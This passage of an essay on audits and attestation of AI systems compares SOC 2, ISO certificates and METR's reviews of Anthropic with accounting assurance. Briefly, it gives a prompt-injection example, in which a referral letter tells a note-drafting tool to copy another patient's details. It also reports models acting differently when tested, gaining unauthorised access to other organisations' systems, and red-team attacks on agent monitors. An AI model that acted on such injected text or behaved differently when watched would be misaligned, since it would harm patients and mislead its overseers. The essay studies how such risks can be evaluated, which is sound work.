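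The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body that runs PCI DSS, went further. According to Vijayan (2015), it argued that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so a breached company could not have been compliant. On that reasoning, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Vijayan thought that Verizon's early results gave the argument some support, but they give little if investigators can nearly always find a fault after a breach. Troy Leach, then the Council's chief technology officer, took a more modest position on its blog, saying that security "can't start and end with compliance".

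Comparisons with other companies are better evidence. *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* (Dissent, 2010) reported Verizon's finding that breached organisations were 50% less likely than others to be compliant. Verizon (2017) found that they also did worse on ten of the 12 main requirements. Hindsight can easily explain the discovery of the one fault that let the thief in, but it is a weaker explanation for poor results on ten requirements. The breached companies were probably less careful in general.

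Even these comparisons have problems. Investigators examined the breached companies after a theft, while assessors examined the others in ordinary conditions, so the two groups did not face equally hard tests. Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry’s Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low* notes that Verizon's own assessors supplied some of the data. Verizon sells those assessments, so it benefits if companies believe compliance prevents breaches.

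People who rely on a certificate also need to know how long compliance lasts. Verizon (2015) found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after an assessor had approved them, so a bank could not treat a recent approval as proof of current compliance. CMMC's yearly affirmation partly addresses this problem, because it gives the official who signs it a reason to check what has changed since the assessment.

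None of these figures shows how much safer a certified company is. To find out, researchers would have to choose similar companies with and without certificates before any breach, then count the breaches over the next few years.

### Reports without real tests

A certificate with a suitable scope is still worthless if nobody properly did the examination behind it. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026. Some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some send their clients to a network of firms that can. An auditor who depends on a vendor for clients has a reason not to delay a report. The accountants who gave this warning, one of whom works for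 Schellman, compete with the fast, cheap firms.

In March, an anonymous author made a much more serious accusation, which Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*. The author alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered compliance software, invented evidence of tests and board meetings and sent clients to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The author also published extracts from allegedly leaked SOC 2 reports, which had identical wording for different companies. Delve had said in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

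Delve denied the accusations, saying that its templates were only starting points, that overlap between reports was normal because many clients use the same standard controls, and that clients could choose their own auditors. The accusations remain unproven, and Sherry notes speculation that the author had links to a competitor. One client, Wispr Flow, reviewed its own security afterwards and found gaps "between policy and implementation", but such gaps could exist without fraud.

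Delve's defence shows how each party can shift responsibility to another. Delve said that it does not issue the reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It also said that clients are responsible for reviewing and finalising their own materials. An auditor could in turn say that it relied on evidence from the client's software. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability.

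The AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities. It has also changed its advice for peer review, in which accountants from one firm check another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If a firm seems to work implausibly fast, reviewers may now select about five examinations by different partners and compare them.

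This is a sensible change, because a copied report can look good on its own. Identical descriptions of a common control are weak evidence of copying, since many companies use the same cloud services and lock their accounts in the same way. It is more suspicious if a bank's software supplier and a five-person start-up have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA says examinations copied in this way do not meet professional standards.

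### A hospital buys an AI tool

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. A certifier checks whether an organisation has a policy on AI, gives people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects problems. Such a certificate, like Anthropic's, gives no assurance about any model. Kim and colleagues list ISO/IEC 42001 among the tools organisations use mainly to govern their own AI, and they want outside examiners to judge both the process and its results, because either alone gives an incomplete picture of a system.

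Suppose a hospital wants a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The vendor built the tool on another company's model, which the vendor trained further on medical conversations. The vendor sends the hospital four documents.

| Document | Layer | What the hospital can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Company | The vendor manages its security risks | Whether this tool resists attack |
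| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Company | The vendor has procedures for managing AI | Whether the notes are accurate |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report, security only | Application | The listed security controls worked last year | Whether the notes are accurate |
| Model developer's system card | Model | How the original model did in the developer's tests | How the model behaves after the vendor's extra training |

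Nobody has examined the tool with this hospital's records, doctors and patients, though the hospital might reasonably think that documents covering all three layers mean everything important has been checked. A patient might say, "I can take most antibiotics, but penicillin gave me a rash." Even if all four documents are accurate, the tool could write "no antibiotic allergies", a tired doctor could approve the note, and the pharmacy could later dispense penicillin that harms the patient.

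The way the hospital connects the tool creates other dangers. Someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter that tells the tool to copy another patient's details into the note. The possible harm depends on which records the hospital lets the tool open. The model's developer could not have tested that setup, because it did not exist when they wrote the system card.

The conclusions in the SOC 2 report also depend on the hospital's controls, such as closing the accounts of nurses who leave. The vendor's auditor does not check these. If the hospital leaves those accounts open, a former nurse may still be able to read patients' notes, even if the vendor's own controls work well.

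This gap may persist as AI assurance develops. In *Journal of Accountancy*'s "A new frontier", Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA predicts that examinations of how well AI works will probably be more common at companies that develop it, while those at companies that use it may focus more on governance. The hospital could then have one report showing that the tool worked in the vendor's tests and another showing that the hospital has a good AI policy, but no report on whether the tool works in the hospital. Danielle Supkis Cheek, who works for an audit software company, describes a "scope negotiation" in which the AI vendor first decides which risks it is trying to guard against. The hospital may have no part in that decision, even though the result affects it.

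Adding processing integrity to the SOC 2 report would help, but an opinion on the vendor's controls over accuracy would not measure how accurate the notes are. A certificate such as AIUC-1 requires direct tests of the application, but usually not in the hospital where it will be used. The hospital would still need a trial in which doctors compared the tool's drafts with recordings of real appointments before anyone relied on the drafts. Several hospitals with the same records software could share the cost of most tests, and each could then check its own local differences.

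### A plain statement of scope

A cheap remedy would be to put a short statement of scope at the front of every report and certificate. It would say what the attestor examined, when and with what access, and what readers may not conclude. For the hospital's SOC 2 report, it might read:

> We tested the security controls for the note-drafting service from July 2025 to June 2026, using the vendor's records and interviews with its staff. We did not test whether the notes are accurate, examine the supplier of the AI model or visit any hospital. This report does not show that the notes are safe to use without a doctor's review.

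A purchasing officer could read this in half a minute and would know what to ask next. The vendor would also find it harder to advertise the report as proof that the tool is safe, because a customer could compare the advertisement with the auditor's words.

The statement would not help people who never open the report. ContractPod's auditor already disclosed important exclusions, but a customer who sees only a badge on a website will miss them. The rules for using the badge could require the same short statement beside it. Auditors' lawyers might also keep adding exclusions to the statement, so the standard would need to limit its length.

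The auditor can warn readers only about gaps it knows of, and the payroll company's auditor might never have heard of the expenses app. A plain statement also cannot reveal invented evidence and does not make anyone examine what the attestor left out.

Buyers could close more of the gap by setting the scope themselves. The AICPA already has a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity. According to the appendix to Blanco-Best's statement, it normally covers the whole company's security programme, including controls that subcontractors operate, and the report is suitable for general readers. If the retailer had insisted on one, the auditor would have had to consider the expenses app. The examination would not cover the accuracy of an AI tool's notes, so a group of hospitals would need a separate accuracy requirement in its contracts. A broader examination costs more, and some small vendors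 could not afford it. Hospitals might therefore require it for a tool that drafts medical notes but not for one that writes the canteen menu.

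## What can an examiner establish about an AI system?

Even when buyers set the scope of an examination, they need an examiner who can reach a conclusion within it. Suppose AI developers pay into a fund, the fund hires an honest attestor with skilled technical staff, and the attestor must pay damages for careless opinions. The attestor's incentives would be about as good as anyone knows how to make them, but it could still sign only opinions that the evidence supports.

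A reader might want any of five statements from it. They run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

1. The company followed its own safety procedure.
2. A safeguard exists.
3. The safeguard fails less often than a stated rate.
4. The model lacks a particular dangerous ability.
5. The risk of a catastrophe is low.

### Criteria

Each of these statements needs criteria. The vaccine company's auditor could set materiality at 5% of profit because nearly every accounting error can be measured in money. Failures of AI systems have no common unit. A developer might accept 30,000 rude answers in 100 million conversations, but 30,000 leaked HIV prescriptions would be a scandal, and even one workable recipe for a pathogen could be unacceptable.

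A usable criterion for the hospital chatbot would define a leak, list the tricks that testers must try, set the highest acceptable rate and specify how sure the attestor must be. Frontier AI developers make few claims that precise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends, but a good score may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

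Risk ratings like "low" are imprecise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals nobody intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cited recent incidents but thought that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The caution was sensible, but an attestor has no grounds for objecting to either label unless somebody defines where "very low" ends.

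Developers also write and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers may have good reasons to update a threshold as knowledge improves, but setting their own thresholds can also make it easier for them to get a favorable assessment, just as a listed company could get a clean audit opinion much more easily if it could rewrite the accounting rules before each audit.

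### Procedures and safeguards

The first statement is the closest to ordinary audit work. If a developer's policy requires a test for hacking skills before staff may use a new model, the attestor can compare the date of each test with the date of first use. If a company has eight new models a year, the attestor can check all eight instead of a sample.

It is difficult for an examiner to know that a list of incidents leaves nothing out, a property auditors call completeness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a list can be incomplete without any dishonesty. The company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff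 discovered a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The fourth incident was not among the original 141,000, so an attestor could not have found it by sampling from them, even at random. The attestor would have needed a separate source, such as network records, to check whether the 141,000 were complete.

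A safeguard can exist and still miss much of what it should cover. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. The statement "Anthropic has filters for bioweapons" would have been true throughout. To check coverage, an attestor needs a list of every route people use to reach the model, and has to trace requests from each route to the filter. Sampling the filter's log wouldn't reveal missing coverage, because the log contains only the chats that went through the filter.

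### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose the attestor makes 10,000 attempts to get patient records out of the chatbot, and all of them fail. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attestor looks for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

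(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a chatbot leaks nothing in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. For 10,000 trials, the bound is about 0.03%, or up to 30,000 leaks if people use the chatbot 100 million times. To lower the bound to 100 leaks in 100 million uses, the attestor would need 3 million trials without a leak.

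The upper bound is higher when some trials fail. If the chatbot leaked four times in 1,000 attempts, it would pass a standard that allows five, but its true rate could plausibly be about nine in 1,000. A standard could avoid this by applying its limit to the upper bound instead of the observed rate.

Testers usually have another AI model check thousands of transcripts for leaks, and this grader can miss some. If it misses half, the upper bound on the leak rate after 10,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.06%. The attestor should therefore plant known leaks among the transcripts and count how many the grader catches.

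The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is likely to hold for an AI system. Suppose the 10,000 attempts consisted of 100 tricks, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the chatbot tends to resist either every wording of a trick or none, the attestor has something closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.03%.

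Attackers don't pick their attempts at random, so random testing can understate the risk they pose. If one phrasing in 100,000 makes a chatbot leak information, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about a 90% chance of finding none. An attacker with cheap software can try a million, expect to find about ten that work, and publish the best. Thousands of people may then use it, and it may succeed nearly every time. The number of leaks would depend on how many people heard about the trick, which no test of the chatbot could reveal.

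Changes in ordinary use can have a similar effect. If only 100 of the 10,000 trials were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish alone is 3%. If a hospital chain in Texas then adopted the chatbot, and 10 million of the 100 million uses were in Spanish, the clean run would be compatible with 300,000 leaks in those uses.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that filters and refusals miss some harmful requests, and that assurance about them weakens as attackers improve. An attestor can partly address this by stating which attacks it tried and when, but it can't quantify the risk from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

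### Why a failed test proves little

A test of ability gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model designs a working cyberattack, it has shown that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. But if it fails the test, the examiner has learned only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Someone else might succeed by letting it search the internet, giving it more computing power or training it on a few hundred good examples.

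A persistent attacker can succeed where a tester failed simply by trying more times. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one, though he would need to recognise it. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may do so more often than the company believes.

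The best evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is a wide margin between what it can do and what the task requires. If experts spend two months helping a model through a ten-step laboratory procedure and it never gets past the second step, it probably can't guide a beginner through all ten. If it reaches the eighth step, an attestor should not offer that assurance. Margins shrink with each new generation of models, however, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* points out that developers have already crossed some of the higher thresholds. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work, and the attestor must again estimate how often they fail against attackers.

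### What the examiner can see

Researchers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the examiner sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds limited internal access, such as to the reasoning the model writes before it answers or to a version with some filters switched off. With white-box access, the examiner can study the model's parameters and watch how its internal values change with each request.

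An examiner with black-box access can count leaks from the hospital chatbot but can't tell why there were so few. A grey-box examiner might switch off the filter and find that the model leaks records in 300 of 1,000 attempts. The hospital would then know that it depends almost entirely on the filter to prevent leaks, and that a fault in the filter would be an emergency.

White-box access is most useful when the examiner suspects that a model's behaviour under test is misleading. The examiner can train a copy on the dangerous task to see whether an ability appears, or search the model's internal values for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But nobody can yet reliably interpret a model's parameters, so finding no sign of deception in them is weak evidence that there is none. The examiner may not know what deception looks like.

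None of the three covers the company's records. An examiner could have every parameter of a model and still not know that a manager had overruled a failed safety test. This is one reason the higher AALs combine access to models with access to documents and staff. An attestor could assess the first of the five statements with access to documents and staff alone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done the closest thing to an audit of a frontier AI developer. METR's list of updates shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

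A May 2026 review shows how an outside reader can improve a company's argument. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Some of that evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model.

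The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

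The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. Anthropic had engaged them before it widened METR's access that month, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

An accountant could not turn METR's review into a clean opinion. Limited assurance requires the attestor to report that nothing came to its attention to suggest the claim was wrong, but several worrying things had come to METR's attention. A disclaimer would fit better, because METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the evidence established it. Readers also have little reason to expect the same conclusion next year, because it rests mostly on what the models could not yet do.

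Even with better access, an attestor would have trouble assessing Anthropic's argument because errors in its parts can compound. The company's risk report divides the case into eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. Suppose, in a much simpler argument, that a model has a 10% chance of a hidden harmful tendency, a 20% chance of acting on it undetected, and a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.2%. If each probability is actually double the estimate, the risk is eight times as high, at 1.6%, and no accepted test can distinguish a 10% chance of a hidden tendency from a 20% chance.

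### The November assessment

METR got much better access for its next study, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

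METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on tasks with clear right answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

| How METR measured the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
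| Anthropic's index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These results show why a numerical threshold isn't enough to make a claim auditable. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An attestor could reasonably support or reject that claim, depending on which models it included and how it analysed their scores. The criteria would have to specify those choices beforehand, as accounting rules specify when a company may count a sale as revenue. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), could conclude only that it was "plausible" that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early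 warning threshold. METR did agree that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's report was still valuable because it showed how close the estimated speed-up was to two, which readers of the public report would not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

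Those readers still can't check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The redactions were much heavier than in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

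Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached a conclusion. A company auditor whose client stopped a test partway through would have to consider issuing a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. METR could only disclose the change, which it did.

### What METR's work had and lacked

| Feature of an attestation | October review | November assessment |
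|---|---|---|
| Confidential evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Agreed, detailed criteria | No | No |
| Examiner decides what to publish | No, Anthropic could veto or redact | Partly, Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Conclusion | The risk is probably low | Progress has probably doubled in speed |
| Licence that a regulator could revoke | No | No |
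| Routine public inspection of the work | No | No |

Both are therefore closer to analyses than to attestations, though METR puts its reputation behind them. Giving no formal opinion left METR freer to publish a best guess, explain why it might be wrong and criticise the company's evidence. An attestor's lawyer might have removed all of this. But METR would also face little legal risk if it were mistaken.

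*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. One member of the team for the November assessment had talked to Anthropic about a job, then received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

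These disclosures let readers judge the conflicts for themselves, but accountants' rules forbid some relationships outright because disclosure doesn't remove the temptation. Still, METR's published criticism of Anthropic is stronger than most audit opinions, which is some evidence that its ties haven't stopped it from speaking openly. Few people can do this work, so a strict rule excluding everyone with friends at a frontier developer might leave an attestor with nobody who could design the tests.

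The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. A Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the six work with hardware and office space that Anthropic supplies, and they need its permission to stay.

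Press coverage adds another expectation gap. AP (2026) summarised the November finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR drew its conclusion about well-specified tasks and considered the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

### Evidence from a company's own auditors

Outside examiners visit for a few weeks or months, while internal auditors are there all year. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the managers they examine do not control their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence, as of December 2025, that assurance at frontier developers covered corporate governance as well as technical questions. The internal teams that six developers promised the White House could begin to provide assurance about governance.

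The paper compares three subjects for internal audit:

| Subject | Example | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Whether monitoring detects misuse | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can overrule a decision not to release | Slowest | Low |

Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases. The paper therefore suggests different schedules for different subjects. A company might check its board's procedures once a year and its monitoring every quarter, and run an audit whenever it plans to release a model.

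An internal auditor might see confidential test results and code that the developer would hesitate to show an outsider. The paper describes safer ways to share such material, such as a secure room that nothing may leave, or access that expires after a set time. It favours having a chief audit executive, employed by the company, bring in outside specialists for particular jobs.

An outside attestor could use internal auditors' work as company auditors do, by repeating some of it before relying on the rest. For example, internal auditors could keep the list of models up to date and record every exception to a safety procedure when it happens. The attestor could then examine those records six months later instead of relying on managers' memories. It should still search for models missing from the list, because the company pays the internal auditors and they may be reluctant to record an exception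 that would embarrass the chief executive.

### A pilot of an assurance process

Researchers have also begun to test whether a standard procedure for examining AI systems is practical. Kim and colleagues designed a process with four components: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, a list of interview questions for each group (from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects), a rubric for scoring the system against good practice, and a template for the final report.

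The researchers tried the process on the document-tagging tool and the housing tool, then interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the process was sound and comprehensive, that different kinds of organisation could use it, and that it could identify problems specific to one system. They also found that examiners need some flexibility and that the timing of an examination matters.

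This is encouraging but limited evidence. The people who designed the process also carried out both trials, and two systems are too few to show how often it would miss a serious fault. A more demanding test would plant faults in a system, give it to several independent teams, and compare what they found. Kim and colleagues say that they need larger and longer studies, and that their framework does not try to prove that a good process causes good results. Neither system resembles a frontier model, so the pilot supports such a process only for ordinary business and government applications.

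### What an attestor could sign now

The table applies the accountants' two levels of assurance to the five statements. It assumes that the attestor has good access and that suitable criteria exist.

| Statement | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | What nobody should sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | Yes, for a stated period and a verified list of models | Yes | That the procedure is good enough to prevent harm |
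| A safeguard exists | Yes, if the attestor traces every route to the model | Yes, for the routes it examined | That the safeguard will stop every attack |
| It fails below a stated rate | Yes, for one version and a defined set of requests | Yes, for a wider range of known attacks | A failure rate against future attackers |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Rarely, and only with a very wide margin | Yes, if skilled testers found no sign of it | That no one could ever draw the ability out |
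| Catastrophic risk is low | No | No | Any opinion that readers could mistake for proof |

A 95% bound from a statistical test does not by itself provide reasonable assurance, because it accounts only for chance in the sample. The attestor also has to consider whether the grader missed leaks, whether the supplier provided the right version of the system, and whether the test requests resemble real ones.

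For the hospital chatbot, the attestor could sign a statement like this:

> In our opinion, version 3.2 of the chatbot leaked patient records in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of the types listed in the standard, in English, between 1 and 14 March. We give no opinion on other languages, later versions or other types of attack.

Ten thousand trials without a failure would be more than enough to support that opinion, provided they covered enough different kinds of attack. A hospital could use the opinion to compare suppliers, but its security staff would still need to watch for new attacks.

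For catastrophic risk, an attestor could sign opinions on parts of the developer's argument, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described and reported all the results. The attestor would have to disclaim an opinion on the argument's conclusion. The disclaimer should be prominent, because readers could easily mistake several clean opinions on the parts for approval of the whole.

An attestor can support an adverse opinion more easily than a favorable one. One leaked record disproves a claim that the chatbot never leaks records, and the attestor can keep the transcript as evidence. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found new weaknesses. An attestor with those results could have given an adverse opinion on any claim that the monitoring was free of such weaknesses.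 If the testers had found nothing, three weeks of work would have supported limited assurance at most.
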